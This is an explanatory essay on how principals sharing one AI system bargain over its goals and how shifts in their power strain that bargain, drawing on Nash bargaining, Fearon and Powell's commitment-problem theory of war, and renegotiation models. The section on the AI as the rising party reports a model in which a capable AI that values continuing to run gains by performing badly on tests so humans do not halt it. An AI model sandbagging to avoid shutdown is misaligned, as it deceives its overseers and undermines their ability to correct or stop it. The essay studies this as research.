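# Renegotiating a shared AI's goals when its principals' power shifts

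## What a bargained AI target is and how power can shift under it

A shared AI is an AI system that acts for several parties, called its principals. They may be people, companies or states, and they rarely want exactly the same things. Before the system runs, they have to agree on its target, meaning the goals and constraints it will follow, which also settles how far it will serve each of them. Their agreement is a bargain, so it reflects how strong each party was when they made it. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating, describes such an agreement well at a single date. But a shared AI may run for decades. In that time, one principal can grow much stronger, sometimes because of the AI itself, while another lets its own research lapse or changes its mind about what it wants.

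### Why rivals might build one AI

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together or build one each. Building separately starts a race, which leaves each nation less time to make sure its system is safe. A joint system removes that pressure, but only if the nations can agree on what it should do when their wishes conflict. If they cannot agree, or if the talks are too difficult, each returns to its own programme. Critch also gives a domestic example, in which a couple buys one household robot and must decide whose commands take priority. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the same reasoning to contracts, treaties and joint ventures.

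Examples of the race are easy to find in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development that September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Joint development exists mostly as proposals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as its model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The project's members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries are already on friendly terms, so the proposal covers only the easier half of Critch's case.

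### Fallbacks, surplus and the Nash solution

Suppose two principals, A and B, build an AI that yields 100 per period, which they can divide however they like. A principal's fallback is what it gets without an agreement, here 20 per period from an AI of its own. (Bargaining theorists call this the "disagreement point", and Critch uses the negotiators' term BATNA, for "best alternative to negotiated agreement".) The fallbacks total 40, so agreement yields 60 more, which is the surplus. Any split that gives each principal more than 20 is better for both than no deal, so A's share could be anywhere between 20 and 80.

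The usual way to pick one split comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash imagined two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill and each knowing exactly what the other wants, and set out conditions their settlement should meet. There should be no other outcome that both would prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they should come out equal. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the settlement. The settlement also cannot depend on the units of utility, the number for how much a party wants an outcome, because those units are arbitrary. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains, where a gain is what a party gets minus its fallback. In the example, an even split gives each party a gain of 30, for a product of 900, while a 60/40 split gives gains of 40 and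 20, for a product of 800.

When the parties can divide the benefit freely, as they can with money, each takes its fallback plus half the surplus. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) puts the same result in a form that is handy here, half the total plus half the difference between the fallbacks:

A's share = 50 + (A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

An extra point of fallback is therefore worth half a point of share, and so is a point that the other side loses.

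Dividing the surplus evenly is a strong assumption. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humanity and AI with a version of Nash's rule in which one side can take more than half the surplus because it is more patient, acts faster or is better at committing itself. The example here keeps the even division so that only the fallbacks matter.

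### The same bargain as shares or as weights

A 50/50 split expresses a bargain in shares. An engineer might prefer to express it in weights, which the AI applies to each principal's interests before adding them up and choosing the action with the highest total. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal (no other policy does better for one principal without doing worse for another) exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Fixed weights are enough if the principals share the same beliefs, but if they disagree about the facts, the priority the AI gives each of them has to shift as evidence comes in.

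At the Nash solution, each principal's weight is inversely proportional to its gain over its fallback. This is because maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and the logarithm of a gain *g* rises at the rate 1/*g*. Near the solution, one more unit of utility for a principal therefore adds about 1/*g* to the sum, which is more when the principal has gained little. In *The Nash bargaining solution*, Rachmilevitch (2023) gives the matching condition for two people dividing a pie. He attributes to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley the result that, under these weights, the Nash outcome has the highest weighted total, as a utilitarian would want, and also gives both sides the same weighted gain, as an egalitarian would want.

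We can check this by hand with Nash's own barter example. Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each in his own units, so their weights are 1/12 and 1/5, a ratio of 5 to 12. A machine that uses these weights to put each object where it adds most to the weighted total reproduces Nash's trade. For example, the ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but 10 and 12 after weighting, so it goes to Jack.

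Now suppose that Bill finds another trading partner and would gain 6 even if the talks with Jack failed. The best trade then leaves the ball with Bill because of his better fallback. He ends up 8 above that fallback, Jack gains 4, and the weights become 1/8 and 1/4, or 1 to 2. Bill's weight has risen relative to Jack's. But at 1 to 2 the ball adds the same amount to the total whichever man has it, so the weights alone no longer determine who gets it.

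That tie is an example of a problem Critch points out. When the set of best outcomes has a flat edge, weights can select the whole edge but not a particular point within it. In the example of A and B, the whole edge is flat. The Nash solution always gives them equal gains and therefore equal weights, and with equal weights every division of the 100 has the same total. With weights of 51 and 49, the AI gives all 100 to one side, so a bargain over a freely divisible benefit has to specify each side's share.

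Another reason not to start from weights is that they can lead to a compromise that a rational player would reject. One such approach is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale and have the AI maximise the sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies compromise among agents who cannot communicate, gives a two-player example in which a standard scaling method leaves one player at −1, when that player would have had 0 with no compromise. Treutlein instead chooses the outcome first, taking into account what each player would get without a compromise, and then works out the weights.

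### Wanting better terms and outgrowing the bargain

A and B agree on 50/50. Later their fallbacks change.

| | Fallbacks (A, B) | Surplus | Fresh bargain (A/B) | A's old 50 compared with leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the founding | 20, 20 | 60 | 50/50 | 30 better |
| After a mild shift | 40, 20 | 40 | 60/40 | 10 better |
| After a strong shift | 60, 10 | 30 | 75/25 | 10 worse |

After the mild shift, A has a grievance but no reason to leave. The same two parties negotiating today would settle on 60/40, but A would lose 10 per period by walking out. Whether A can get better terms depends a good deal on what happens if new talks fail. If failure dissolves the old bargain, the fallbacks are 40 for A and 20 for B, and A can expect 60. If the old bargain stays in force, failure is worth 50 to each side, so there is no surplus to divide and the split stays at 50/50.

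After the strong shift, A does better outside the agreement than under its terms, so it would lose nothing by carrying out a threat to leave. Separation would still be wasteful, since A would get 60 and B 10, which is 30 less per period than they get together. Any split that gives A between 60 and 90 is better for both than separation, so B has good reason to concede something. How much is less clear, because slightly more than 60 would be enough to keep A in, while a completely new bargain would give it 75.

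The two conditions turn on different numbers. A can hope for better terms from a fresh bargain as soon as the gap between the fallbacks moves in its favour, whichever side moved. It outgrows the bargain only when its own fallback passes its own share, here 50, and B's position has no bearing on that. Nor does the even division of the surplus. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* also works out a case in which each party's bargaining strength equals its fallback, so that a good alternative counts twice. By that formula A would claim 64 after the mild shift and 82.5 after the strong one. It would still prefer the old 50 to leaving in the first case, and leaving to the old 50 in the second. (All of this concerns one date at a time. A bargain that every principal prefers to leaving at every date is self-enforcing, which is a stronger property.)

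### Where a shift in power comes from

Formal models often hold bargaining power fixed for convenience. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), which models how coalitions grow through a series of binding agreements, does this but acknowledges that it is unrealistic, because "in reality bargaining power is itself an outcome". For a shared AI, four sources of change in the principals' bargaining power are worth distinguishing.

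The simplest way for power to shift is through growth outside the bargain. If A's economy expands, or its engineers find a cheaper way to train models, its fallback improves, meaning what it could get without the joint project. Governments already think about AI in these terms. The think tank CNAS (2026) has proposed a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops, with scenarios ranging from neither having AGI to both having it.

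Power can also come from the shared AI itself. A may reinvest its 50 a period, or learn from running the system how to build its own. This can happen without anybody intending it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simulated grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next, and compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant in the same place. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in between 27 and 96 percent of the environments. These figures do not carry over to an AI that serves both parties, because the bystander was not a principal and the assistant's objective gave it no weight. It is more suggestive that the rate varied dramatically with the assistant's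 objective when the layouts were held fixed. If the same holds for shared systems, A and B's choice of target will partly determine who is strong when they next negotiate.

B may also lose capability while A's stays the same. If a shared AI does B's work, B has little reason to keep its own researchers and data centres, and once they are gone its fallback drops. If B's fallback falls from 20 to 10 and A's stays at 20, a new bargain gives 55/45. A can now ask for more, but it has no more reason to leave unless B's decline also improves A's prospects outside the agreement. The strong shift combines both changes. A's rise to 60 alone would move a new bargain to 70/30, and B's loss adds the last five points to make it 75/25.

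A change in beliefs or values is unusual because it can affect the bargain even when nothing outside the principals changes. A principal can only estimate its fallback, so if B comes to think, rightly or wrongly, that it could do well alone, it will bargain accordingly. Critch notes that this gives a party an incentive to exaggerate its fallback. By the formula above, overstating it by 10 gains the party 5 a period if the other side believes it. A change in values alters what a share is worth to the party that holds it. Suppose that after the mild shift A comes to care less about what the shared AI produces, so that its half is now worth only 35 to it, while its fallback is still worth 40. A would then do better on its fallback than under the bargain, even though it is no stronger than before.

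Bargaining theory takes the parties' fallbacks as given, whatever their source. Mohseni stresses that a fallback is what a party gets if talks fail, not what it had before the parties met, so a weaker side can accept a peaceful and efficient agreement and still end up worse off than if the two had never met. If the fallbacks in the example shift further, to 80 and 0, a new bargain gives B 10 a period, half of what it could have had alone at the founding. B might well accept because it has nothing better, and still think it is owed the old 50. Whether the bargain will hold once power has shifted is therefore a separate question from whether it should.

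## Why a rising principal's promises may not be believed

A bargain can fail before power shifts, because the principals expect the shift. Suppose principals A and B both expect A to be much stronger next year. A sincerely offers to keep to the old terms, but next year A will be able to insist on better ones, and B will have little choice but to accept. If that prospect is bad enough, B may prefer to act now, while it still has the means. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because a party cannot bind its future self to keep it.

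Political scientists developed the theory to explain war. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that widely used textbooks now treat war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than some agreement they might have reached without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons why rational leaders on both sides might miss such an agreement. One is that each side has secrets and a reason to bluff about them, much as a principal has a reason to exaggerate its fallback. The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has any secrets.

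### Fearing the peace

In Fearon's model, one state makes a demand in each period, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. The first state's chance of winning a war rises after the first period and then stays constant. From then on, it will demand as much as its rival will concede without fighting. The most it can do to compensate the rival in advance is to demand nothing in the first period. If that does not make up for the rival's smaller share in every later period, the rival attacks at once, although both states would have preferred a peaceful division on fixed terms.

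The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. It can distrust its rival without thinking badly of it, since in this model the two understand each other's motives perfectly and the distrust comes entirely from their situation. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight now.

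Fearon's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder, and Austria would have had to accept it. He does not think this logic alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk that it would not.

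### Powell's condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in other scholars' models of coups, secessionist wars and party politics. His later article, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), reduces it to one inequality. The inequality applies to two parties dividing a stream of benefits when they cannot commit to future divisions, each can use some form of power to secure a share for itself, doing so destroys part of the benefit, and the amount each could secure changes over time.

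Suppose principals 1 and 2 share an AI that yields one unit of benefit per period, and both value a unit next period at δ times a unit now. With δ = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. Powell calls this total B (unrelated to principal B in the earlier example). M1(t) and M2(t) are the amounts that principals 1 and 2 could secure by acting alone at date t. They are fallbacks in the usual sense, except that each is a total over all the periods to come.

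Principal 1 is about to grow stronger. To keep principal 2 from acting now, it must offer at least M2(t). It can hand over all of this period's benefit, which is 1. From the next period on, it can credibly offer no more than B − M1(t+1), because by then it could secure M1(t+1) for itself and nobody would expect it to accept less. Its best credible offer, valued today, is therefore

1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]

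If this is less than M2(t), principal 2 acts. The inequality becomes easier to interpret after some rearranging. The stream B consists of one unit now plus the same stream starting a period later, so B = 1 + δB, and the best offer equals B − δM1(t+1). Bargaining then fails when M2(t) is greater than B − δM1(t+1). Moving the terms around and subtracting M1(t) from both sides gives Powell's condition:

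δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side is the shift in power, measured by how much principal 1's fallback grows in one period, after discounting. The right side is the surplus. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

Now let M1 be 2 and M2 be 6, so that the surplus is 2. If M1 is going to rise to 7, the best credible offer to principal 2 is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 7) = 3.7. Principal 2 can secure 6, so it acts now. The shift is 6.3 − 2 = 4.3, more than twice the surplus. Principal 1 ends up with 2, though it would have settled for 3 and left 7 to principal 2. It cannot credibly promise this split because, even if it gives away everything this period, it will be able to take 7 from the next period on. That is worth 6.3 today and leaves too little for principal 2.

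If M1 rises only to 4, the shift is 1.6 and the best offer is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 6.4, so the deal holds. Principal 1 must still give principal 2 at least 0.6 of the current unit, because the later periods are worth only 5.4 to principal 2. The deal fails if M1 rises above about 4.4.

### Seizing, copying, sabotaging or quitting

Powell says that a party that acts early "locks in" a payoff. In his main examples it does this by going to war, but a party sharing an AI has more varied ways to do it, and some are worth much more than others.

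The mildest response to a partner's expected rise is to quit the joint project early. In the earlier example, the joint AI yields 100 per period, and A and B could each get 20 from an AI of their own. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the joint project is worth 1,000 in total and B's own AI is worth 200. If A's fallback is about to jump from 20 per period to 60, A can still credibly offer B up to all of this period's yield plus everything above A's new fallback in later periods, which is worth 100 + 0.9 × (1,000 − 600) = 460. That is far more than 200, so B has no reason to leave early, even though its terms will be much worse later. B would do better by quitting early only if A's fallback were about to rise above roughly 89 per period.

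But suppose B runs the data centre and could seize the system, which would leave B with an expected 60 per period after the damage. Seizure is then worth 600 to B, so an offer of 460 is too little. The shift in power is the same as before, but it is now dangerous because B can seize the system today. Who has physical custody of the machines therefore affects the bargain, even if nobody ever intends to misuse it.

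Copying the model is harder to classify. It need not damage the original, and it gives the copier a system as good as its partner's. The harm comes later, when the joint project has become two rival ones and the race the principals wanted to avoid begins again. Sabotage does not directly benefit the saboteur, but it may keep the other side from pulling ahead.

The less a fight would destroy, the smaller the shift in power needed to provoke one. Powell calculates that when fighting between patient states destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, the declining side prefers to fight if the other side's chance of winning is going to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points when fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, and a little over 5 points when it destroys a twentieth. So a shared AI that one party could take over intact is riskier, in this respect, than one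 that would be ruined in the struggle.

The same threshold applies to the advantage of moving first. Powell points out that a party that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to strike, which itself shifts power. Suppose a struggle would destroy a fifth of the benefits. If moving first rather than second raises a principal's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, no division of the benefits will deter both principals from striking first. A shared AI could easily create an advantage this large if one principal can lock the others out by changing the access keys.

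An actor that expects to lose power can also secure its interests by peaceful but inefficient means. Powell discusses work by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo on parties that expect to lose office. Such a party may protect its policies with procedures that its successors cannot easily undo, even though this makes the policies too rigid to adapt to new circumstances. It does so because a party that is rarely in power can do little to punish opponents who overturn its work. A principal that expects to decline could likewise demand restrictions on the shared AI that make it less useful to everyone, including that principal.

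Fast progress in AI makes large shifts more likely because the condition concerns the shift between one chance to respond and the next. A government that needs a year to pass a law or build a data centre faces a year's progress as a single step. The rising principal can compensate for a small step out of current benefits, but if AI improves quickly, that principal may have nothing large enough to offer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states competing to develop artificial superintelligence and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them achieves it. Sharing an AI, which the essay does not address, removes some of the reason to compete but also puts each principal close enough to the system to seize it.

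Two further results of Powell's apply to principals that are states or companies. First, keeping a partner in check costs money for as long as the arrangement lasts, so getting rid of the threat may eventually look cheaper. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Second, factions inside a principal can have a commitment problem with each other. A faction in office may reject a settlement that is good for the country if conflict improves its chances of staying in power. Its rivals would gain by compensating it for accepting the settlement, but they cannot bind themselves to pay once they are in charge. A company's management could abandon a good joint AI agreement for the same reason.

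### Giving up future power

The rising side could bargain away the growth that frightens its partner. Fearon mentions this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that it works in a model where two states negotiate over two periods about both a territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. If they can divide those resources as finely as they like, they never fight, however large or rapid the expected shift. The rising state's promises become believable because it gives up enough of its future strength that it will later be too weak to profit from breaking them.

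States have done things of this kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers when the United States was on course to overtake Britain, and carrying it out meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, placed two industries essential for war under a common authority that could impose fines but could not physically enforce them. Chadefaux argues that the Community's main security value was to give France early warning if Germany began to rearm, while leaving Germany's economy free to grow.

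The closest equivalent for AI would be joint control of chips and data centres. This might fall short because, as Chadefaux acknowledges, some sources of power, such as knowledge and experience, cannot be handed over. A research team, for example, cannot give up what it has learned about building better models. He thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because intangible strengths mostly multiply material ones, so a state can offset them by giving up more of its material strength. For AI, this would mean repeatedly tightening a limit on computing power as methods improve, and somebody would have to judge how fast to tighten it.

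Power can also shift in steps that can't be divided. Chadefaux gives the example of a first nuclear weapon, where a state can concede too much or too little but nothing in between. A shared AI might have a similar threshold, such as the point when a principal's own system can take over the work of improving itself.

The third exception concerns patience. When benefits and power are the same thing, as with money or territory, giving up power means giving up something valuable in itself. Fearon found in 1996 that equally patient states still avoid war here, provided that power changes smoothly. Chadefaux shows that they may fight if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does. The declining side then asks for a large concession now to protect its later position, and the rising side thinks it is too much to give up. A start-up that needs revenue this year and a government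 that plans in decades could fail to agree for this reason.

### Shifts that are chosen, hidden or slow

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object to Fearon's basic model, in which power shifts by itself, because most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that states choose to make. If everyone can observe that choice perfectly, peace prevails, because the declining side threatens to strike as soon as the other begins to invest, and so the other does not begin. If the investment may escape detection, a state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to prevent. Its rival, knowing this, may strike on suspicion alone.

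This fits AI fairly well, because training a rival model is a decision a principal has to make. A principal would struggle to hide a very large new data centre from partners who can inspect it. Those partners would be much less likely to notice that a few researchers had found a more efficient training method, or that someone had used the shared system for private research at night. Inspection rights therefore help settle disputes about who broke the agreement, and they can also remove the reason to break it, though only for the kinds of growth that inspectors can see.

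The effect is different when the declining side does not know whether its interests conflict with the rising side's, as in *Hedging for Better Bets*. By containing the rising side to a limited extent, the declining side makes feigned friendliness less attractive, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. This is enough to avoid a preventive war even when the shift in power is large, unless the declining side already knows that their goals are incompatible. That exception makes the result less reassuring for principals who share an AI, because they usually know that they disagree at least about how to divide its benefits.

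Krainin (2015) shows that even a fairly slow shift in power can cause preventive war if it persists, though the war may come only after a delay. To see why, suppose in Powell's example that M1 rises from 2 to 4 in the next period and to 5.5 in the one after. The first step alone is small enough for the deal to hold, as before. But two periods from now principal 1 will be able to take 5.5, which is worth 0.81 × 5.5, or about 4.5, today. Even if principal 1 gives away everything until then, principal 2 can get at most about 5.5 in total, less than the 6 it can secure now. Principals who check only whether the next period's shift is tolerable would miss this.

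Historical evidence for all these arguments is plentiful but difficult to interpret. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Powell regards long civil wars as further support, because after years of fighting neither side can have many secrets left about its strength, which makes bluffing a poor explanation. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that statistical tests are difficult because the theory concerns what leaders expected to happen to their power, while most data record only the power they had. Chadefaux also suspects a selection effect, in which states often hold back from growing in ways that would alarm their neighbours, so the dangerous shifts never appear in the record.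 The logic of the commitment problem is secure, but we cannot infer from past wars how often it would break up a shared AI project.

### When the AI itself is the rising party

Mohseni models the same problem between humanity and AI over two periods. After the first, humans can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI and keep the first-period terms. If they let it continue, the two sides reach a new agreement that reflects the AI's greater strength. Humans halt whenever the new agreement would leave them worse off than the old one. This can be wasteful, because some division of the later, larger benefits may be better for both sides than halting. If the AI could bind itself in advance to a second-period division, the wasteful halts would disappear.

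Mohseni is cautious about how a commitment device might work. Any such device has to bind a party that may one day outthink its enforcers, and its terms will reflect who was strong when it was built. The best time to build one is therefore while humans can still halt the AI. Another of the paper's results resembles the problem of hidden investment. If humans would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI may gain by performing badly on tests. This holds even for an AI with good intentions, as long as it values continuing to run, so the concealment doesn't prove bad intentions.

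Among principals, the rising party is a person, company or state, and the AI is part of what they are dividing. Acting early here means quitting or seizing the system, which destroys the existing terms, whereas halting preserves them. Principals can also ask the shared AI to hold each of them to the agreement, an option missing from Mohseni's model.

Each problem can still become the other. In Mohseni's model, humans let the transition continue if the AI cares enough about them, since they can then expect decent treatment without a promise. Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much those people care about everyone else. If A gained control of the shared AI, B would be in the position of Mohseni's humans, and how well B did would depend on A's goodwill.

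## Three tests of a stable bargain

Suppose neither principal acts early, and A and B still share the AI 50/50 when A's fallback rises. Whether their bargain is stable depends on what might upset it. A bargain is renegotiation-proof if the principals will never all prefer to replace it with another. It is self-enforcing if every principal always prefers it to leaving. It is time-consistent if applying the same bargaining rule again later would produce the same terms. The 50/50 split gets a different result on each test.

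| Test of the 50/50 split | Fallbacks 40 and 20 | Fallbacks 60 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation-proof, if something enforces it | Passes: B loses by any change that helps A | Passes, for the same reason |
| Self-enforcing | Passes: A would get only 40 alone | Fails: A would get 60 alone |
| Time-consistent under Nash's rule | Fails: a fresh bargain gives 60/40 | Fails: a fresh bargain gives 75/25 |

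The names of these tests are easy to confuse. *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001), which collects research on games whose conditions change continuously, lists "time consistency", "dynamic stability", "agreeability" and "acceptability" as headings for the same question of whether a bargain that beats going it alone at the start will still do so later. *Cooperative differential games with transferable payoffs* (2018) also calls an agreement time-consistent if no player would rather abandon it partway through. This is the self-enforcing test in the table. Recalculating the terms is a harder test, which 50/50 can fail even when nobody wants to leave.

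### Why forgiveness weakens punishment

A shift in power does not give the principals a joint reason to change an efficient bargain. A and B divide a fixed 100 points, so every extra point for A comes from B, and B can refuse any change as long as a court or the AI's design holds them both to 50/50. A bargain fails this test only if it is wasteful. For example, if the founding terms include a restriction that now lowers each principal's payoff by 5 per period and protects neither, both will want to lift it.

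But enforcement often relies on threats, and the chance to renegotiate can make a threat less credible. Suppose the principals agree that the shared AI will shut down permanently if either of them cheats. At the founding, a shutdown would reduce each principal's payoff from 50 to 20 per period. Once A has cheated, B would lose 30 per period by carrying out the threat, and both would be better off ignoring the cheating. A can foresee this, so the threat deters A less than it seems to.

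Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, built a theory on this observation. Two players repeat the same game indefinitely and can talk after every round. They agree on a plan for what each will do after any history, including how they will punish cheating. The plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if neither player can ever gain by departing from it alone, and if it can never lead to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation in the same plan. If it could, they would agree to skip the worse one. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, developed the same idea independently.

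The prisoner's dilemma shows which punishments survive renegotiation. In the version in economist Ken Binmore's *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A threat to defect forever does not survive, because both players would do better by agreeing to cooperate again. Suppose instead that the cheater must cooperate for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 3 in that round, so has no reason to end the punishment early. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, which is worth 1.8 today, so cheating leaves the player worse off. Refusing the punishment does too, since the player gains 1 now but faces another round of punishment and again loses 2.

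For a shared AI, the equivalent is a fine. The system keeps running, and the principal that cheated hands over part of its share for a while. The total stays at 100, so the victim has no reason to forgive. But the fine has a limit, because the cheater must prefer paying it to leaving. With the same discount factor, A's half of the benefit is worth 500 in total. At the founding, leaving is worth 200 to A, so it would pay a fine of up to 300. After the mild shift, leaving is worth 400 and the limit falls to 100. After the strong shift, leaving is worth 600 and A will not pay anything. A's growth therefore weakens B's ability to punish it well before A has any reason to leave.

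The amount of cooperation this rules out varies by game. Farrell and Maskin found that renegotiation strictly limits cooperation in many games. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost any finite two-player game, sufficiently patient players have at least one plan that is both efficient and weakly renegotiation-proof. The weak test compares a plan only with itself. Farrell and Maskin prefer a stricter test, in which the players may also switch to a different credible plan, but some games have no plan that passes it.

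### Leaving, and calculating again

Principals that are states or large companies may have no one they trust to enforce a bargain. The tutorial *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) argues that rational players have no reason to keep an agreement when they can do better by abandoning it, whatever they announced beforehand. It cites the many disputes between spouses, business partners and countries that end up in court.

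Without an enforcer, the bargain has to be self-enforcing, but a range of terms meets that requirement. A's share can be anywhere from 40 to 80 after the mild shift, and from 60 to 90 after the strong one.

Time consistency is more demanding because a bargaining rule picks a single point. Haurie pointed out in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976) that the Nash solution generally lacks this property when conditions change during the game, so the terms players calculate at the start differ from those they would calculate later. Under Nash's rule, a time-consistent bargain is also self-enforcing, because a new bargain never gives anyone less than their fallback. A self-enforcing bargain may not be time-consistent, as the 50/50 bargain after the mild shift shows.

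The mathematician Leon Petrosyan proposed a remedy in the 1970s. The principals use the bargaining rule once, at the founding, to settle how much each will receive in total. They then schedule the payments so that, at every later date, what each is still owed equals what a new bargain would give it.

Suppose A and B both know at the founding that A's fallback will rise from 20 to 40 in the second period and stay there. The whole stream is worth 1,000. A's fallback over all periods is worth 20 + 0.9 × 400 = 380 and B's is worth 200, which leaves a surplus of 420. Under Nash's rule, A should therefore get 590 and B 410. A constant split of 59/41 would achieve this, but in the second period A would have 590 still to come, while a fresh bargain would give it 600, so A would want to reopen the terms. A schedule of 50/50 in the first period and 60/40 afterwards has the same value to each of them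 at the founding and gives A no reason to reopen the terms in the second period.

The remedy works only if the parties foresee A's rise, because no schedule written at the founding can match a rise that surprises everyone. B also still suffers its loss, which is now written into the contract. If B can seize the system, Powell's condition still applies, and B may prefer to seize it before the worse terms begin.

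### Moving the terms as little as possible

Economists who study agreements without an enforcer have found a rule that lies between keeping the old terms and recalculating them. The parties keep the terms until one of them would leave, then move them only as far as keeps that party in. After the mild shift, A and B change nothing. After the strong shift, A's share rises to 60, the least that will keep it, and stops there. B keeps 40, when a fresh bargain would have left it with 25. (A fresh bargain after the mild shift also gives 60/40, but that is a coincidence.)

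Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out a version of this least-change rule for wages in 1988, where a worker can leave for another job, and an employer can hire someone else, at the going rate. Narayana Kocherlakota studied a similar problem in mutual insurance in 1996. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the general form. In its model, two households with uncertain incomes help each other through bad times without a legal contract. A household that breaks the arrangement loses all future help and may also suffer a direct penalty, such as social stigma.

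The model tracks the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, which is how much one more unit of consumption would be worth to one household compared with the other. Each combination of incomes has its own range of acceptable ratios. The households keep last period's ratio if it lies in today's range. Otherwise, they move to the nearest end of the range, where one of them is indifferent between staying and leaving.

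For a shared AI, this ratio corresponds to the relative weights in the objective. If each principal values its share logarithmically, so that doubling the share is always worth the same amount, the ratio is A's share divided by B's. Moving from 50/50 to 60/40 then raises A's relative weight from 1 to 1.5. If the AI's total benefit grows while no principal is close to leaving, the percentages do not change.

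Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on data from three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than a model with complete insurance or one in which past transfers do not matter. It fully explained how consumption responded to changes in income, but it explained the distribution of consumption less well, because wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. This is good evidence that people can sustain such arrangements without courts, but weaker evidence that states or companies can, because they have far fewer peers to shame them for breaking an agreement.

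The rule is efficient in the model because at least one household is risk-averse (it dislikes swings in its consumption). An unnecessary change in the ratio removes some insurance without any benefit. If A and B care only about average amounts, every share for A between 60 and 90 is equally efficient after the strong shift, so efficiency is no reason to stop at 60. A start-up that needs its share to survive would value steadiness more than a rich government would.

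If A threatened to leave unless it got 75, it would gain nothing from carrying out the threat, because it would get only 60 by leaving. This holds even though separation would leave B 30 per period worse off than 60/40. Ligon and colleagues also show how to make the rule renegotiation-proof. The parties respond to a breach with the efficient terms that are worst for whoever committed it, instead of separating. If A commits the breach, these terms are 60/40, which is the most B can get while A stays, so B has no reason to concede more. 60/40 can therefore last if both sides expect it to, but much the same argument would support 75/25 if they both expected that.

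The arithmetic so far compares one period with another, which is correct only if the shift is permanent. Suppose A's fallback is 60 now but will return to 20 next period, and that a principal who leaves cannot come back. Leaving is then worth 60 + 0.9 × 200 = 240 to A, and staying at 50 is worth 500. Leaving becomes attractive only if A expects its advantage to last at least 14 periods.

An expected rise in A's fallback also affects whether A stays. If the fallback is 40 now and will be 60 from next period on, leaving today is worth 580, more than A would get from 50 per period forever. But because A knows that the rule will raise its share to 60 next period, staying is worth 50 + 0.9 × 600 = 590. A therefore stays, and the terms can remain at 50/50 for now.

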